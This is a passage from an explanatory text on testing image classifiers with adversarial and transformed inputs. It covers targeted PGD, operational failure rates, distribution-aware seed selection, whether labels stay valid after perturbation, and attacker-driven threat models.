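Targeted attacks, in which the tester chooses which wrong label the model should predict, are a simpler way to add variety. Harel-Canada and colleagues used only untargeted attacks so that the coverage term could change the image in any direction. Nothing in their setup prevented the predictions from drifting towards a few labels.

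Suppose a tester has 9,000 seeds for a ten-label classifier, 900 for each label. If the tester divides each group of 900 equally among the nine wrong labels, each pairing of a true label with a wrong one gets 100 attempts. The suite takes 9,000 runs, the same as one untargeted run per seed. Running all nine targets on every seed would take 81,000 runs, but would show which wrong labels the attack can reach from each seed.

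Many targeted runs will fail, either because the model gives the target label to no sample within the budget or because the search misses one that exists. The tester can still record the successes in a table of true labels against wrong ones, and try more steps or restarts for the empty cells. With 100 labels there are 9,900 possible confusions, so the tester would have to choose targets, such as the few labels that the model considers most probable for each seed.

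Targeted PGD controls which wrong label the model gives, but not the cause of the error. A model might read two stop signs as speed limits for different reasons, or confuse many pairs of labels because of one weakness. Every test case is also still a small adjustment to individual pixels, so targeted PGD would probably leave some of DeepHunter's failures unrepaired.

### Changes outside the budget

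Rain, blur, poor light and a tilted camera change an image in ways that a per-pixel budget mostly excludes. If a black bar on a white sign moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along its edges change by the full brightness range, about 32 times a budget of 8/255, but a viewer would barely notice. Brightening the whole image by a tenth of the range is a change of about three times the budget.

The projection step removes such images from a gradient-sign suite, so no return rule, ranking score or choice of target can add them. Testers who want them need another generator. DeepHunter rotates and blurs images. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two tools for testing self-driving cars. DeepTest applies geometric transformations, and DeepRoad uses a generative model to add weather such as rain or snow to road scenes. DeepRoad is not designed to raise neuron coverage, but its images exposed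 new faults.

These changes usually have only a few settings, such as an angle or the strength of the blur, so a tester can try many combinations without a gradient. The results are also easy to interpret. If a sign reader fails whenever the camera tilts by more than 12°, an engineer can describe the fault and test for it again after retraining. However, simulated changes are not always representative. If the van's camera never tilts by more than 3°, a suite of larger tilts represents the camera's use no better than a PGD suite does.

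### Failure rates in ordinary use

A failure rate on worst-case samples does not measure how likely a model is to fail in operation, just as a crash test shows what happens to a car at a given speed but not how often drivers crash.

In the two-coordinate example used to explain PGD, suppose again that the model errs whenever the gain exceeds 0.15. With small steps, PGD always ends at one of the two maxima, and the model errs at both, so PGD finds an error every time. A change drawn uniformly at random from the same region causes an error only about 12% of the time. The difference between the two rates is usually much larger on a real image, because the effects of random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out.

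The mix of seeds matters as well. In the following invented example, PGD finds a failure around every image of all three kinds, so robust accuracy is 0%:

| Kind of image | Share of use | Failure rate under ordinary disturbance | Contribution to failures in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign in clear weather | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Stop sign in rain | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| Tram crossing at dusk | 1% | 12% | 0.12% |

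The model fails on 0.30% of the images it receives in use. If the tester weighted each kind of image equally, the estimated failure rate would be 4.4%, nearly fifteen times the actual rate.

The last column also helps with choosing seeds. Tram crossings at dusk make up 1% of use but cause 40% of the failures, so they should get a large share of the testing budget. Choosing seeds only by how common they are would mostly select clear stop signs, while going only by how easily they fail could select an even rarer scene that hardly affects anyone.

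Distribution-aware testing combines the two criteria. It needs an operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs in use. A tester can then proceed as follows:

1. Estimate how often each kind of input occurs in use.
2. Estimate how easily the model fails on each kind.
3. Multiply the two, and take more seeds from the kinds with the highest products.
4. Search near those seeds for failures that ordinary disturbances could cause.

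Gradient-sign methods can help with the second step, since a short PGD run quickly shows whether a seed has a failing sample nearby. The run does not show how much of the neighbourhood fails, so the tester also has to try the kinds of disturbance expected in use. If most seeds in the suite come from failure-prone kinds, the tester has to weight the results by the profile before quoting a failure rate.

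The profile is the weakest part of the method. Nobody can list the probability of every possible image. Counting images by group, as in the table, is easier but ignores differences within each group. A training set can stand in for the profile only if it was collected under the conditions of use. CIFAR-10, for example, has the same number of images for each label, which few real applications would match.

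Selection can also move a gradient-sign suite further from ordinary inputs. In an exploratory study, Wang, Wei and colleagues fitted a set of detectors to each network's internal outputs on its training images. A detector reports an abnormal state when those outputs fall outside the range that is normal for the training data. They then used each selection rule to draw 2,000 test cases from the FGSM and PGD pools, and counted the abnormal states. The results for CIFAR-10, where the network had 39 detectors, were as follows:

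| Selection rule | Abnormal states | Average per test case |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 716 | 0.4 |
| K-Multisection | 3,009 | 1.5 |
| Random | 3,841 | 1.9 |
| Bi-End | 7,661 | 3.8 |
| Clover | 15,623 | 7.8 |

Wang, Wei and colleagues suggest that test cases with more abnormal states are harder and may teach the model more, although they do not claim that a higher total makes a better suite. A tester who wants typical inputs would prefer a lower total. By this measure, the rule designed to find locally representative test cases chose the samples least like the training data.

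### Whether the label is still correct

A failing test case is evidence of a fault only if its assumed label is right. If a perturbation turns a handwritten 1 into something people read as a 7, a model that classifies it as a 7 is correct. Counting this as a failure inflates the failure rate, and adding the image to the training data with the label "1" trains the model to misclassify it.

Gradient-sign test cases inherit the label of their seed, which is safe when the budget ε is small but less safe as it grows. The PGD runs in the neuron-coverage study allowed changes of 0.1 to 0.3 per pixel, about three to ten times 8/255. Such changes may leave an MNIST digit readable but obscure a small colour photograph. Other generators can also make the inherited label wrong. For example, a tool that rotates digits needs a limit on the angle, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9.

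Automatic measures of image quality do not check whether a perturbed image keeps its original label. Harel-Canada and colleagues used the Inception Score, which is high when a separate network recognises one clear label in each image and many different labels across the set, and the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares statistical summaries of two sets of images. A perturbed image of a frog that the separate network confidently classifies as a truck would still count as clearly recognisable under the Inception Score.

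Yang and colleagues point out that a large perturbation can break the implicit rules of realistic data, in which case a wrong answer may not indicate a fault in the model. Their quality measures therefore include the size of the perturbation and the structural similarity between a test case and its seed. These compare each image with its original, which is closer to what a tester needs. They still cannot guarantee that the original label is correct, because a short pen stroke in the right place can change which digit an image shows while leaving most of the image untouched.

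People can estimate how many failures are valid by checking a random sample. If 15 of 100 sampled images no longer match their original labels, about 850 of 1,000 failures are probably valid, give or take 70. Checking the same number for each generator would also make comparisons fairer, because a generator that produces more invalid images may otherwise appear to find more faults.

A correctly labeled test case may still be rare in use. An image perturbed by 2/255 per pixel can look identical to its seed and clearly keep its label, yet a camera may never produce that pattern of changes. For gradient-sign suites with small perturbation budgets, this rarity is a more serious weakness than incorrect labels.

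### When an attacker chooses the input

An attacker looks for inputs that fail instead of drawing them from ordinary use, and someone who wants a stop sign misread needs only one image that works. The relevant rate is then the share of seeds that have any failing sample within reach, even if random noise would cause the same failure only once in a million tries. In the invented example, the robust accuracy of 0% correctly describes the danger from an attacker, whereas the operational rate of 0.30% would understate it.

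Gradient-sign inputs are worth testing, even if they are rare in use, when an attacker could really make the changes they contain. An attacker who can alter the image file can set every pixel precisely, but one who can only put stickers on a road sign cannot, so PGD's samples poorly represent what the second attacker could do.

Testers who expect an attacker can do without an operational profile, but they still need test cases from more than one kind of generator. An attacker can rotate the image, blur it or use another search method, and Yang and colleagues found that retraining on gradient-generated samples does not fix such failures. Wang, Chen and colleagues likewise warn that adversarial training may overfit to the attack used to generate its examples.
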